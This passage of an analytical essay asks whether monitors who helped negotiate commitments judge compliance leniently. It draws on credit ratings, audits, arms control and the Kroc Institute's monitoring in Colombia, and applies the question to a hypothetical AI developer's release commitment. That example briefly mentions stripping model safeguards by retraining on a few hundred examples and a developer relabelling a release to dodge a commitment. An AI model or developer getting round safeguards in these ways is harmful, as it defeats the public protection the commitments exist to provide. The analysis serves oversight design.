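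Carriere-Swallow and Marzluf (2021), in *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts*, found that financial variables strongly predicted the errors, and that forecasters could have observed those variables at the time. The staff had therefore neglected useful information. That fits the selective attention described earlier, but it also fits a forecasting model that omits financial data.

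In the Fund's programmes for low-income countries, the current account (roughly, what a country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad) consistently did better than staff had projected. This is some evidence against a general bias towards optimism, which might have made staff too optimistic about the current account as well as growth. But people buy fewer imports when the economy is slow, so the lower growth may partly explain the better current account, which weakens this evidence.

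Waivers would be more direct evidence, since each one is a decision about a missed condition. But a high number of waivers would not prove leniency, because a drought, for example, may have made a condition pointless, and the Board makes the final decision. To isolate the staff's bias, the Fund would need to ask people who did not negotiate the programme what they would recommend about the same missed conditions.

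### Credit ratings

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pays investors from a pool of debts. Its issuer divides it into slices called tranches. The AAA tranche is supposed to be the safest because the other tranches absorb losses first. Issuers like this tranche to be large because investors accept a lower return on anything rated AAA.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that assembled collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) consulted the rating agencies about what structure would earn the rating they wanted. The agencies then rated the result, and the issuer paid them. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) describes many of the new structured products as engineered to obtain high ratings. CDOs made from other asset-backed securities later accounted for 42% of the write-downs at financial institutions worldwide.

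For example, the agency's model might imply that $65 million of a $100 million pool can be rated AAA, which leaves $35 million of other tranches to absorb losses. If analysts adjust the AAA figure upwards to $75 million, that protection falls to $25 million, and a $30 million loss would reach investors in the safest tranche.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) rated by one of the top agencies. They found that the agency frequently made adjustments beyond its main model that enlarged the AAA tranche. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranche, and the factors that should have explained them mostly did not.

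We would expect that pattern if analysts were working back from a desired size. It could also arise innocently if experienced analysts knew the model was sometimes too harsh and so made the largest corrections to the lowest results. But then the heavily adjusted CDOs should have held up as well as the rest, and they were later downgraded more severely. The downgrades are not a perfectly independent check, because rating agencies also decide those, and by then the agencies had good reason to look strict.

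The other main explanation for the failure is that the models were wrong. *Credit Rating Crisis* notes that the agencies relied on cash-flow simulations prone to error. Securities backed by mortgages accounted for 64% of structured-finance downgrades in 2007 and 2008, so one bad assumption about the housing market could have done a lot of damage without anyone favouring a client.

A second comparison answers this objection fairly well. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of a single agency: the ratings division, which rated new CDOs, and the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards. Both used the same model, so a faulty model could not explain a difference between them. The ratings division chose more favourable inputs than the surveillance department did.

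Griffin and Tang found that neither changes by the issuer to the debts in the pool, nor a long gap between the two reports, nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key rating criteria. The CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded.

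This is stronger evidence of leniency than the World Bank or IMF cases provide. It is poor evidence about the effect of participation alone, because the departments also had different financial incentives. The ratings division dealt with issuers while a sale was at stake, and its committee probably had more discretion over the inputs. The staff who had discussed the structure with the issuer were in the same department as those whose business depended on closing the deal.

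### Auditors who also advise

Many auditors also sell advice to the companies they audit. In 2001, companies in the United States began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Researchers could then look for signs that payments for other services made auditors lenient.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used these disclosures to study two signs that managers had adjusted reported profits. One was a company just meeting or beating analysts' forecasts, and the other was large *discretionary accruals*. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash, such as a sale the customer has yet to pay for. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals should be and treat the remainder, the discretionary part, as a rough measure of how much its managers have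 adjusted the figures.

Johnson, Nelson and Frankel's working paper *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services* (2002) found that companies that paid more for non-audit services scored higher on both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself scored lower. The share prices of companies with high non-audit fees also fell slightly when the fees became public. The paper interprets these results as a sign that advisory work ties an auditor economically to its client. However, it found no connection between non-audit services and other earnings benchmarks.

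The results held up poorly when Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) repeated the tests and adjusted the accruals for company performance. A fast-growing company may have unusual accruals and also need a lot of advice, even if its auditor overlooks nothing. With the adjustment, the accruals results changed, and the connection between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no systematic evidence that auditors compromised their independence when clients bought more advice.

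Accruals are an imperfect measure of an auditor's judgement, because the company's managers produce them and the auditor only decides whether to object. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied going-concern opinions, which are closer to a breach finding. In these opinions, the auditor warns that a company may not stay in business. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor who favours clients that pay higher non-audit fees should issue fewer of them to those clients. The researchers found no significant association between non-audit fees and the likelihood of a warning. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

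In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not, and separated the fees the companies paid their auditors by type of service. This breakdown is useful for studying the effect of participation, because some services create a much more direct self-review threat than others.

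If self-review makes auditors lenient, companies that bought system design or internal audit services from their auditor should have had to correct their accounts most often. Neither service was significantly associated with more corrections. A category of unspecified services had some association with more corrections, while companies that bought tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often. The auditor may have learned something useful from the tax work, but careful companies may also be more likely to buy it.

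All four studies are limited because companies choose how much advice to buy and from whom. A company with something to hide might buy a lot of advice to win its auditor's favour, or buy none to look respectable. The studies also measure averages, so they could miss a few badly compromised audits among thousands of ordinary ones. Still, they give little evidence that advising a client generally makes an auditor lenient, and the lawmakers who banned several of these services in 2002 relied more on suspicion than on measured effects.

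### The Stolt-Nielsen amnesty

In the cases so far, any bias has mostly favoured the party under review. A dispute between the US Justice Department and the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen may be an example of bias against that party.

Since 1993, the department's Antitrust Division has run a programme that encourages companies to confess to price-fixing. The first company to confess can avoid prosecution if it meets conditions that include cooperating with the investigation. Stolt-Nielsen reported a cartel in the shipping of liquids such as chemicals in parcel tankers. In 2003 it signed a conditional leniency agreement that followed the department's model letter, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2008). The department had written the template and agreed the deal, and it was also responsible for deciding whether the company had honoured the agreement.

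Overlawyered's *U.S. v. Stolt-Nielsen* (2006) recounts that the agreement broke down in less than three months, when the Division accused the company of misrepresenting the timeline of the conspiracy. The company asked a federal court to prevent an indictment. In January 2005 the court agreed, holding that Stolt-Nielsen had not breached the agreement. In that ruling, *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States*, the judge also held that a court must decide whether there has been a breach before the government can treat such an agreement as void.

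An appeals court lifted the injunction in 2006 without deciding whether there had been a breach, and a grand jury indicted the company and two of its executives that September. A second trial judge, Kauffman (2007), heard evidence on that question and dismissed the indictment in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A.* According to the summary in Trade Regulation Talk (2007), the court found that the department had failed to prove a material breach and that its decision to revoke the amnesty was unreasonable and unfair. The department said it was "disappointed with the ruling" but respected the court's role in deciding the facts, and it did not appeal.

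Unusually, two outsiders examined the same alleged breach as the participating monitor, and both disagreed with the monitor. The department might have been severe for several reasons. It had given up the chance to prosecute the first company to confess. If that company had misled it, the agreement looked like a mistake, and future applicants might conclude that they could be less than fully truthful. Revoking the amnesty also gave the department another defendant after it had already received the company's evidence about the cartel.

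But the Justice Department may have been reacting to the facts. It told the court that it revoked the agreement because of information it learned only after signing, and that it had not received the benefit of its bargain. A prosecutor who had no part in the negotiations might have done the same. The ruling also depended on who had the burden of proof, and a finding that the government's evidence of a material breach was insufficient does not show that the company behaved perfectly.

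One case cannot establish a tendency, and this one is especially unrepresentative because of how it reached court. Kowal (2005), in *Court Protects Defendant's Due Process Rights in Criminal Antitrust Case*, notes that the government had never before tried to withdraw from an amnesty agreement. If the Division had overlooked breaches by other companies, nobody would have had a reason to sue, so no judge would have reviewed its decision. Even if the Division was too severe in the one amnesty it revoked in the programme's first ten years, it could have been too lenient in many other cases.

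### Treaty negotiators and treaty verifiers

The longest debate over whether the same officials should negotiate agreements and judge compliance has been in American arms control, but it has produced very little measurement. From 1961 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an independent body, did both. Before it closed in 1999, it had a separate bureau for verification, so the separation that people later defended was between bureaus of one agency.

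When the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it proposed to divide the verification staff between a special adviser and a deputy in the larger arms control bureau. The U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected in a 1999 report that the main advocate for verification would have far less standing than the officials who reached agreements or had to maintain good relations with countries that might break them. The committee did not want compliance analysts to report to people who might be embarrassed by a finding of noncompliance or worried about annoying a foreign government.

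The law that followed created an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. The committee also wanted that official's reports to reach Congress with as few changes as possible, with any objections from other bureaus in an annex. This is sensible because readers can see both the compliance judgement and the diplomatic reasons for softening it.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inspection Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) concluded that the new bureau had developed the independence and "autonomous voice" that Congress wanted. But staff complained of turf battles among the three arms control bureaus, and colleagues elsewhere resented the verification bureau's wish to have a say on every issue. The inspectors suggested turning it into a smaller specialised unit that reported directly to the Secretary of State. Its head would still need Senate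 confirmation.

The bureau's annual report to Congress on other countries' compliance allows a crude comparison of the periods before and after the bureau became separate. In 1999, before the separate bureau existed, the report was three months overdue, and the most recent edition then available had no unclassified mention of any specific violation of START, a major nuclear arms treaty with Moscow. In 2004, with the bureau in place, the inspectors still found the report "woefully behind schedule", so independence evidently did not make it punctual. However, lateness may result from a shortage of staff or a quarrel over intelligence, and it is not evidence of whether the findings were right.

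The separation did not last. In 2005 the department added implementation and some arms control work, including strategic arms control, to the bureau's duties. In 2010 it made the bureau responsible for more of the policy and negotiation. Golan-Vilella, in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*, reports that Senator Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected. Lugar wanted a "wall of separation" between officials who negotiate agreements and those who verify them. He thought that without it the Senate would have less reason to believe what it heard about new treaties.

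The department replied that a single bureau would build verification and compliance into agreements from the start. This argument has some merit. Paula DeSutter, who ran the verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, gave an example of what can go wrong in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles barred the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles. In 1990 the United States learned that there were SS-23s in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Whether Moscow had broken the treaty depended on whether it still "possessed" missiles that it said it had given away.

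DeSutter used the dispute to argue for clear definitions, because terms that seem obvious to negotiators can become unclear once someone's conduct is in question. Someone who expects to judge compliance is more likely to notice such terms in a draft. That is a reason to let verifiers comment on the wording, but it does not show that negotiators should also decide who possessed the missiles.

Nobody has properly tested which arrangement works better. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2009), the congressional watchdog, reviewed the 2005 reorganisation and found that the department could not show that the changes had achieved all their objectives. Congress let the 15-day review period for the 2010 merger expire without acting.

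The most serious allegations since then come from Poblete (2025), in *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe*. Yleem Poblete, who headed the merged bureau during Donald Trump's first presidency, told a House subcommittee that officials had manipulated the internal approval process to change the scope and conclusions of the compliance report, and that department lawyers had reversed determinations they had already cleared. Her testimony gives few details that an outsider could check, and she was arguing for a reorganisation that would have enlarged her old bureau. She mostly blames intelligence officials, lawyers and staff with their own policy agendas, and does not claim that they were defending treaties they had negotiated.

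The department has since consolidated further. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball 2025) describes a plan to combine the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary instead of two, and reports officials' concerns about lost expertise and less time for senior attention. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, defended the completed reorganisation to the Senate, testifying that it has strengthened the department's international security work (DiNanno 2026). Like almost everyone who has testified about these bureaus, he has an obvious interest in the account he gives.

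### Participation and payment

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the rating agencies, where the judges had both helped with the product and stood to gain from its sale. If *a* is the effect of having helped and *m* is the effect of the money, the gap between the two departments is roughly

$$\text{gap} = a + m + \text{any interaction between them}$$

and no amount of data on the gap alone can separate the terms. Payment can certainly bias a judge who has negotiated nothing, as a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat found. It is harder to find a case in which participation varies and money does not.

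World Bank and IMF staff come closest, since the borrower does not pay them for a favourable report. Their optimism suggests that *a* may be above zero, but it may also reflect career incentives, since a reputation for successful programmes presumably helps them. If *a* were large, however, auditors who had designed their clients' systems should have had more corrections to make later, and Kinney and colleagues did not find that. In the study by Frankel and colleagues, higher audit fees went with fewer signs of manipulated profits, so a higher fee does not always mean a more obliging auditor and may just reflect more work.

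Moore and colleagues' flat-fee agents showed bias without being paid for leniency, but only when they had taken a side. The institutional record therefore gives good reason to worry about a monitor that helped design a developer's safeguards and earns more if the model is released. It leaves the size and direction of the bias uncertain for an unpaid monitor that only helped choose the 20% threshold.

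| Case | Who took part | Who judged | Comparison | Direction of error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Staff who agreed and supervised projects | Staff of the same Bank, sometimes a later team leader | IEG's rating of the same project | Lenient | Moderate for a gap, weak for negotiation as its cause |
| IMF | Staff who negotiated the programme | The same staff, with decisions by the Board | Actual growth, private forecasts | Optimistic, mainly in crises and high-profile cases | Moderate for optimism, weak for participation as its cause |
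| Credit ratings | Agency staff whom issuers consulted on structure | The agency's ratings division | The agency's model, its surveillance department, later downgrades | Lenient | Strong for leniency, but payment and participation overlap |
| Company audits | Audit firms that sold advice | The same firms | Companies that bought less advice or different services | Lenient in one early study, mostly no clear effect in later ones | Mixed, since companies choose what to buy |
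| Stolt-Nielsen | Justice Department | Justice Department, until the courts ruled | Two trial judges | Possibly severe | Weak, a single unusual case |
| US arms control | Officials who negotiated treaties | Verification staff, at first separate and later in the same bureau | Reports and inspections before and after reorganisations | Unknown | Very weak, mostly argument and testimony |

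## What a participant knows that an outsider does not

A monitor who spends months negotiating commitments learns things that no compliance file contains, such as why a clause exists, what each side gave up for it and where the developer wanted more room. This knowledge may justify accepting some bias. But some of it comes from general expertise rather than the negotiation, and an outsider could learn some of the rest.

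### Purpose, concessions and evasions

The invented developer promised to release its model only if its safeguards were "adequate". Suppose the negotiators wanted this clause because users had stripped the safeguards from another model by retraining it on a few hundred examples. Everyone at the talks knew this, but nobody wrote it down. An outsider might attack the safeguards with clever prompts, find that they hold, and report that the developer complied. A monitor who attended the talks would first check whether the safeguards survive retraining.

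That monitor also knows which compromises produced the text. For example, the developer may have accepted the 20% threshold only after the other side dropped a proposed limit on use by the company's own staff. An outsider who finds staff using the model before the test might report a breach of a promise the developer had refused to make, while the participating monitor would correctly be more lenient.

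Negotiations can also reveal how a developer might try to get round a clause. If the developer's lawyer spent a week trying to change "release" to "general release", a participant will look closely when the developer later offers a "preview" to 200,000 customers. An outsider has less reason to find the label suspicious.

The main objection is that a monitor whoLed or joined the talks can substitute memory for the agreed words. Investors, customers and most of the developer's engineers did not attend the talks and can rely only on the text. If the monitor finds the developer non-compliant because of an unwritten understanding about retraining, those engineers will have had no way to know the standard. If the unwritten understanding is more lenient than the text, the public will get less protection than the text seems to promise. The two sides may also remember the understanding differently,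 and then the monitor's memory prevails only because the monitor makes the assessment.

A monitor's knowledge of the negotiations is still worth using, because the monitor can rely on memory to decide where to look without making it the standard for a breach. A monitor who remembers the argument over "general release" can ask how many customers have the preview and compare the answer with the published word "release", a comparison anyone else could repeat. If the finding depends on what the negotiators meant by "adequate", the monitor can ask both sides to confirm that meaning in writing, or report that the text does not make the meaning clear.

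A monitor who concentrates on the evasions remembered from the talks has less time to look for those that nobody thought of, and a newcomer may be better at finding them.

### Skill, trust and access

Few people can tell whether a dangerous-capability test measured what it should. A score of 19% could mean that the model lacks the capability, or that it often refused to answer. Someone who knows the test well would check for refusals, while a general auditor might only check the arithmetic. Homewood and colleagues' ratings suggest that people with this skill mostly work for evaluation firms, the same firms a developer would ask for advice.

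This argument supports using experts, but they need not have negotiated the commitment, since another evaluator could know the test equally well. Qualified evaluators can be scarce, though. Suppose only six organisations can run the test properly. If the developer consults four of them about the draft, banning participants from monitoring leaves two, and one of those may work for a competitor. In a field that small, a developer that asks widely for advice can be left without an independent reviewer.

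Skill also does not simply remove bias. Doing the task first stopped the Barcelona managers from favouring their own hires, but it may have left them biased against the people they had rejected.

Trust and access are harder to pass on to an outsider. A developer may show an embarrassing record to someone it has worked with for months, and its engineers may answer that person's phone call. A stranger with the same formal rights might get only what they ask for. But the developer may trust the monitor because it expects sympathy. It also has a reason to be less frank during the talks if it knows that its negotiating partner will later judge it. It might not admit, for example, that retraining defeats its safeguards.

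The parties can write much of the access into the commitment by giving whoever does the monitoring a right to see specified records. A participant probably keeps some advantage, because the commitment can't make an engineer willing to volunteer information that no request covered.

### Drafting for one's own use

Someone who expects to apply a clause is more likely to notice if it is vague, as the dispute over SS-23 missiles suggested. If asked to monitor "adequate safeguards", they might propose that the safeguards stop at least 95 of 100 attacks on a list fixed before testing begins.

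This argument has two problems. A drafter who will later apply the clause may prefer a vague word because it leaves them more discretion. They may also choose to measure what is easy to count rather than what matters. The 95-in-100 rule is easy to apply, but it allows a release even if one of the five successful attacks exposes instructions for a weapon.

An adviser could also comment on the draft and leave the compliance finding to someone else. But an adviser who knows that someone else will have to apply the wording may take less care over it. An experiment with mediators gives some reason to take this worry seriously.

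### An experiment with mediators who might have to rule

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, studied how people behave when the person helping them to agree may later impose a decision. At a community mediation centre, they randomly assigned disputants and third parties to one of three procedures. All three began with mediation and differed only in what happened if the disputants failed to agree.

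| Procedure | If mediation failed | Disputants' behaviour | Third party's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation only | The hearing ended | Less problem solving, more hostility and competition | Higher |
| Mediation, then a ruling by the same person | The mediator decided the dispute | More problem solving, less hostility and competition | Higher |
| Mediation, then a ruling by a different person | Someone who had not attended the mediation decided | In between | Lower throughout |

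The disputants may have behaved best when the mediator might soon rule on their case because they wanted to make a good impression on that person. Their behaviour was intermediate when a different person would rule, so part of the improvement may have come from the prospect of any ruling.

In the study, mediators who knew that someone else would decide the dispute were less involved from the start. If drafters react the same way, having someone else do the monitoring could lead to worse drafts, even if it leads to fairer findings.

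The researchers measured behaviour during mediation. They did not test whether mediators who later ruled on the dispute decided correctly, or whether what they had heard in mediation biased them, so the experiment cannot show that a participant makes a better judge. Disputants who behave well may even withhold information, since wanting to impress a future judge gives them a reason not to admit fault.

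The timing also differs from compliance monitoring. These third parties could rule only if the disputants failed to agree, whereas a monitor judges whether someone has kept an agreement. A mediator at the centre would therefore never have had to find a breach of a settlement they had helped write.

Other research on mediation comes closer to the question of compliance but does not answer it. Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* cites earlier studies in which people complied more often with mediated outcomes than with court decisions, but people who manage to settle may have easier disputes or better relations to begin with. It also cites a finding that a procedure combining mediation and arbitration did less harm to the parties' relationship than adjudication. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes*, Pruitt and colleagues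 later analysed 73 recorded mediation sessions in Buffalo to learn what led to long-term success. That study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether using the same person for both roles helped.

### The Kroc Institute in Colombia

The Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, advised on how to monitor the November 2016 peace accord between the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas, then took on the monitoring itself. By the institute's own account in *Methodology for Monitoring Implementation of the Colombian Peace Agreement*, its researchers began supporting the negotiations in Havana in 2012, with research on the accord's content and on long-term verification. When a deal looked close, they proposed a new monitoring method to the two delegations. The parties accepted it, and in section 6.3.2 of the accord they named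 Kroc to design the method and give technical support to the bodies responsible for verification.

Kroc had recommended a system that would give it years of work. But its proposal also drew on the weaknesses it had found in how earlier accords were checked, which is the kind of expertise that supporters of letting monitors take part in negotiations have in mind.

In 2016 and 2017, Kroc divided the accord into 578 "stipulations", commitments concrete enough to observe and measure. Its researchers score each one from 0 (not begun) to 3 (complete). A score of 1 means work has started but will probably not finish on time at the current pace, while a 2 means finishing on time still looks feasible. Choosing between 1 and 2 requires a forecast, so a monitor who wants the accord to succeed has some room to be generous.

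The *Final Agreement* (2016) between the government and the FARC gives a commission, rather than Kroc, the formal job of verifying whether the accord is fulfilled and settling disputes about its interpretation. The commission is made up of three delegates from each side, so Kroc is the nearest thing to an outsider in this arrangement.

The Kroc Institute's position gives it access to both sides. A Kroc Institute (2022) handout lists among its sources government agencies and the think tank of Comunes, the party that former FARC members founded. In *Monitoring of Peace Agreement Implementation*, Abdenur concludes from the Colombian case that such partnerships should start early, ideally before the parties sign the accord, and be written into it. This seems sensible advice about access and preparation, but a single case cannot show that Kroc judges compliance better than a newcomer with the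 same data and access would.

#### Keeping to the text

Kroc has tried not to substitute its own view of the accord for the accord's text. In March 2020 the newspaper El Tiempo ran a headline that 40% of the accord had been carried out, and critics questioned Kroc's rigour. Kroc replied in its *Declaración del Instituto Kroc sobre la entrevista con David Cortright* (2020) that the headline misrepresented an interview with the director of its monitoring programme. He had said that 40% of implementation was complete or under way. Kroc's data showed 25% of the stipulations complete and another 15% at an intermediate stage, so his statement was accurate, but readers could easily think that more of the accord had been completed than was the case.

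The same statement explains why Kroc gives all 578 stipulations equal weight. The accord does not rank its promises, and Kroc thought that the signatories and civil society should decide which matter most. Its researchers had advised the negotiators for four years and presumably had opinions on this, so keeping those opinions out of the scores took some restraint. But equal weighting makes the overall percentage less informative, because a promise to distribute three million hectares of land counts no more than a promise to appoint one director.

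Whoever chooses what to count also affects the result, even if every later score is fair. Kroc finds that 36% of the stipulations are complete, but Caracol Radio's *Contraloría tras 10 años del Acuerdo Final* (2026) cites a Kroc figure of 57% for the indicators in the accord's implementation plan. Both figures could be correct, but they would give a newspaper reader very different impressions.

Kroc discussed its method with the government and the FARC for more than a year. It adopted many of their suggestions but refused those that would have threatened its independence or made it a judge of implementation. The refusals suggest that Kroc took its independence seriously, but the two parties still helped design the method used to review them.

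#### Signs of bias

Infobae's *The Economist lanzó duras críticas a la implementación del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) gives Kroc's ratings for November 2025, nine years after the signing. Kroc rated only 36% of the stipulations complete, 21% intermediate and 35% minimal, and found that work on the other 8% had not begun.

Low scores can protect the reputation of the accord, so Kroc could still be defending its earlier work despite these figures. MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años con un 36%* (2026) reports that Juan Manuel Santos, the president who signed the accord, blames many of the country's problems on the failure to implement it. The current president, Abelardo de la Espriella, thinks the accord itself was a mistake. Someone who believed in the accord could comfortably publish a score of 36%, because it suggests that Colombia never fully tried the accord.

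Criticism from inside Colombia points to a different bias. In Sur's *El informe del Instituto Kroc a cinco años de la firma*, Albeiro Caro Fernández complains that Kroc's fifth report used diplomatic language about a government that had badly damaged the peace process. He writes that the report did not mention the murders of former fighters, while the previous one had exposed the government's failings. He suspects that Kroc did not want to influence an election campaign. He objects to the report's emphasis and omissions, but does not claim that Kroc scored particular stipulations too generously.

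Kroc's other duties, rather than attachment to its early advice, could explain a mild tone. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, describes Kroc's tasks as measuring compliance and helping decision-makers improve it. Kroc also tries to build trust between the parties, and gives them confidential briefs alongside its public reports. A monitor that depends on officials for information and hopes they will take its advice has a reason to be polite. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Navigating the shift*, Kroc's May 2026 report proposes 16 actions to keep implementation going. If the government adopts them, Kroc will also have to assess the results of its own advice.

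Other monitors provide only a partial check. A technical secretariat prepares information for the international figures whose role under the accord is to comment on progress. CERAC's *Verification Methodology* sets out the secretariat's own criteria, which are whether the action happened, was on time and matched the text. But it also lists Kroc as the secretariat's main source of information, so the two assessments could share the same omissions.

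The comptroller's office, which audits the Colombian state, offers a more independent comparison on land awards. Kroc's researchers report that officials awarded 40,052 hectares in a recent period up to October 2025, and that this was more than half of all the land awarded since the signing. The total was therefore under about 80,000 hectares, or 2.7% of the three million promised. In July 2026, Caracol Radio reported the comptroller's total as 107,000 hectares, or about 3.5%. The figures look compatible, given the later date. But this is weak evidence about bias, because counting hectares is much easier than judging whether a programme is likely to finish on time.

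A better test would be to have researchers with no connection to the negotiations rescore the stipulations using the same evidence. Someone could try this, because the Kroc Institute has released its original data and its *Codebook for PAM Colombian Barometer data paper* (2025) explains the variables in the dataset. If the new scores differed mainly on stipulations close to Kroc's earlier advice, that would be evidence of self-review, whereas differences across all the stipulations would more likely come from the scoring rules.

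The trust that helped bring monitors into the accord has weakened since the change of government. MercoPress reports that the United Nations mission will stop monitoring rural reform at the government's request. The mission is a separate monitor, but Kroc could face a similar problem, because a relationship with the people who negotiated an agreement is less useful once their successors regard the agreement as a mistake.

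### Better information against reluctance

A simple signal-detection model, a standard way to study decisions from uncertain evidence, can be used to calculate how much better informed a participating monitor must be to make up for a reluctance to find breaches, given a set of numbers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that developers have broken their commitment in 20% of the cases a monitor reviews. A missed breach does the public 3 units of harm, and a false finding of breach does 1. The monitor sums up the evidence in a score, *x*, which is higher when the evidence looks worse for the developer. The score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 if the developer complied and *d* if it did not.

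*d* therefore measures how well the monitor can tell breaches from compliance. A randomly chosen breach looks worse than a randomly chosen compliant case 76% of the time when *d* = 1 and 86% of the time when *d* = 1.5.

If the monitor thinks the probability of breach is *P*, clearing the developer has an expected cost of 3*P*, and finding a breach has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. An unbiased monitor should therefore find a breach when *P* is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A participant may also suffer a personal cost, *k*, from finding a breach, perhaps because of pride or a threat to its reputation. It then requires a probability of

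$$\tau = \frac{1+k}{1+3}$$

With *k* = 1, the monitor wants to be at least 50% sure. Bayes' rule turns this into a cutoff for the evidence, above which the monitor finds a breach:

$$c = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)$$

The monitor misses a share Φ(*c* − *d*) of breaches and wrongly faults a share 1 − Φ(*c*) of compliant developers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected loss to the public per review is

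$$L = 0.2 \times 3 \times \Phi(c-d) + 0.8 \times 1 \times \big(1-\Phi(c)\big)$$

This leaves out *k*, because only the monitor bears it. For an outsider with *d* = 1 and *k* = 0, the cutoff is about 0.79. The outsider misses 42% of breaches and wrongly faults 22% of compliant developers, which gives a loss of 0.42.

| Monitor | *d* | *k* | Breaches missed | Compliant developers wrongly faulted | Expected loss |
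|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 22% | 0.42 |
| Participant who knows much more | 1.5 | 1 | 57% | 5% | 0.38 |
| Participant who knows a little more | 1.2 | 1 | 71% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Outsider given the participant's knowledge | 1.5 | 0 | 29% | 17% | 0.31 |

The participant with *d* = 1.5 causes the public a smaller total loss than the ordinary outsider but misses more breaches. In 1,000 reviews with 200 breaches, the participant misses about 114 and the outsider about 83. Those 31 extra misses add about 92 units to the public's loss. But the participant makes only about 38 false findings, compared with the outsider's 172, which reduces the loss by about 135 units. Anyone worried mainly about undetected breaches would still prefer the outsider.

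That preference is reasonable if a missed breach is worse than assumed in the model. The model sets the loss from a missed breach at 3 units. With both cutoffs unchanged, the outsider does better once that loss exceeds about 4.4 units.

A participant's knowledge has to improve their judgement enough to outweigh their reluctance, so showing that they know something useful is not sufficient. The participant with *d* = 1.2 does worse than the outsider, and the two break even when the participant's *d* is a little over 1.3.

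An unbiased outsider given the participant's knowledge does better than either of the original choices, missing only 29% of breaches and lowering the loss to 0.31. To match the better participant's loss of 0.38, the outsider's *d* only has to rise from 1 to about 1.19, a little under two-fifths of the participant's advantage. A briefing and a good written record of the drafting might achieve that, though they would not transfer an engineer's trust.

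In the model, the monitor knowingly weighs their reluctance when making findings, but a sincere misreading of the evidence could do the same damage. For a monitor with *d* = 1.5, setting *k* to 1 raises the cutoff by 0.73, from 0.94 to 1.67. A monitor who felt no reluctance but read every file 0.73 points too favourably would make the same findings.

The results depend heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured for a real monitor. If *k* is 1.5 instead of 1, the participant with *d* = 1.5 misses 70% of breaches and causes a loss of 0.44, slightly worse than the ordinary outsider. The two perform equally well when *k* is about 1.4.

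*k* can also be negative, if the monitor wants to prove its independence or argued for a stricter threshold and lost. With *k* = −0.5, the same participant finds a breach whenever the probability of one is above 12.5%. It misses only 13% of breaches but wrongly faults 35% of compliant developers. Its loss is 0.36, so by this measure the severe participant does slightly better than the reluctant one, but it makes about 282 false findings in 1,000 reviews instead of 38.

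## When courts treat earlier involvement as disqualifying

Nobody has measured *k*, what a monitor personally loses by finding a breach, and a judge's attachment to their own earlier work is just as hard to measure. Courts therefore look at what the judge did before the case and ask whether that history makes bias too likely. The cases involve judges who questioned suspects in secret, approved prosecutions, promoted statutes or joined settlement talks before ruling on the matters that resulted. These roles cover most of the ways a monitor might have taken part in making a commitment.

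### Judging one's own cause

Under an old legal maxim, no one may judge their own cause. It applies most clearly to people who profit from their own rulings. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), the English judge Edward Coke objected to London's College of Physicians fining a doctor when it kept half of every fine. James Madison, quoted in Mother Jones (2016), gave the usual reason for the maxim, which is that a man's interest would bias his judgement and might corrupt his integrity.

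The maxim that no one should judge their own cause applies less clearly to a monitor that earns nothing from its finding. Most of the modern cases depend on how far a judge's earlier work on a matter makes it the judge's own cause.

A litigant can try to prove *actual bias*, meaning that the judge in fact favoured one side. This is very difficult, because judges deliberate in private and may not know their own leanings. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Justice Anthony Kennedy of the US Supreme Court said that people readily see bias in others but struggle to notice their own. Moore and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this, since the agents in them noticed only a small part of their own bias.

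Courts also disqualify judges for *apparent bias*, which requires no proof of what the judge was thinking. The British test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit Limited* (2003), Lord Steyn said the key was whether the public would perceive a possibility of unconscious bias. He borrowed a description of a reasonable member of the public as "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, calls the observer mythical. In practice, a judge has to imagine what the observer would think.

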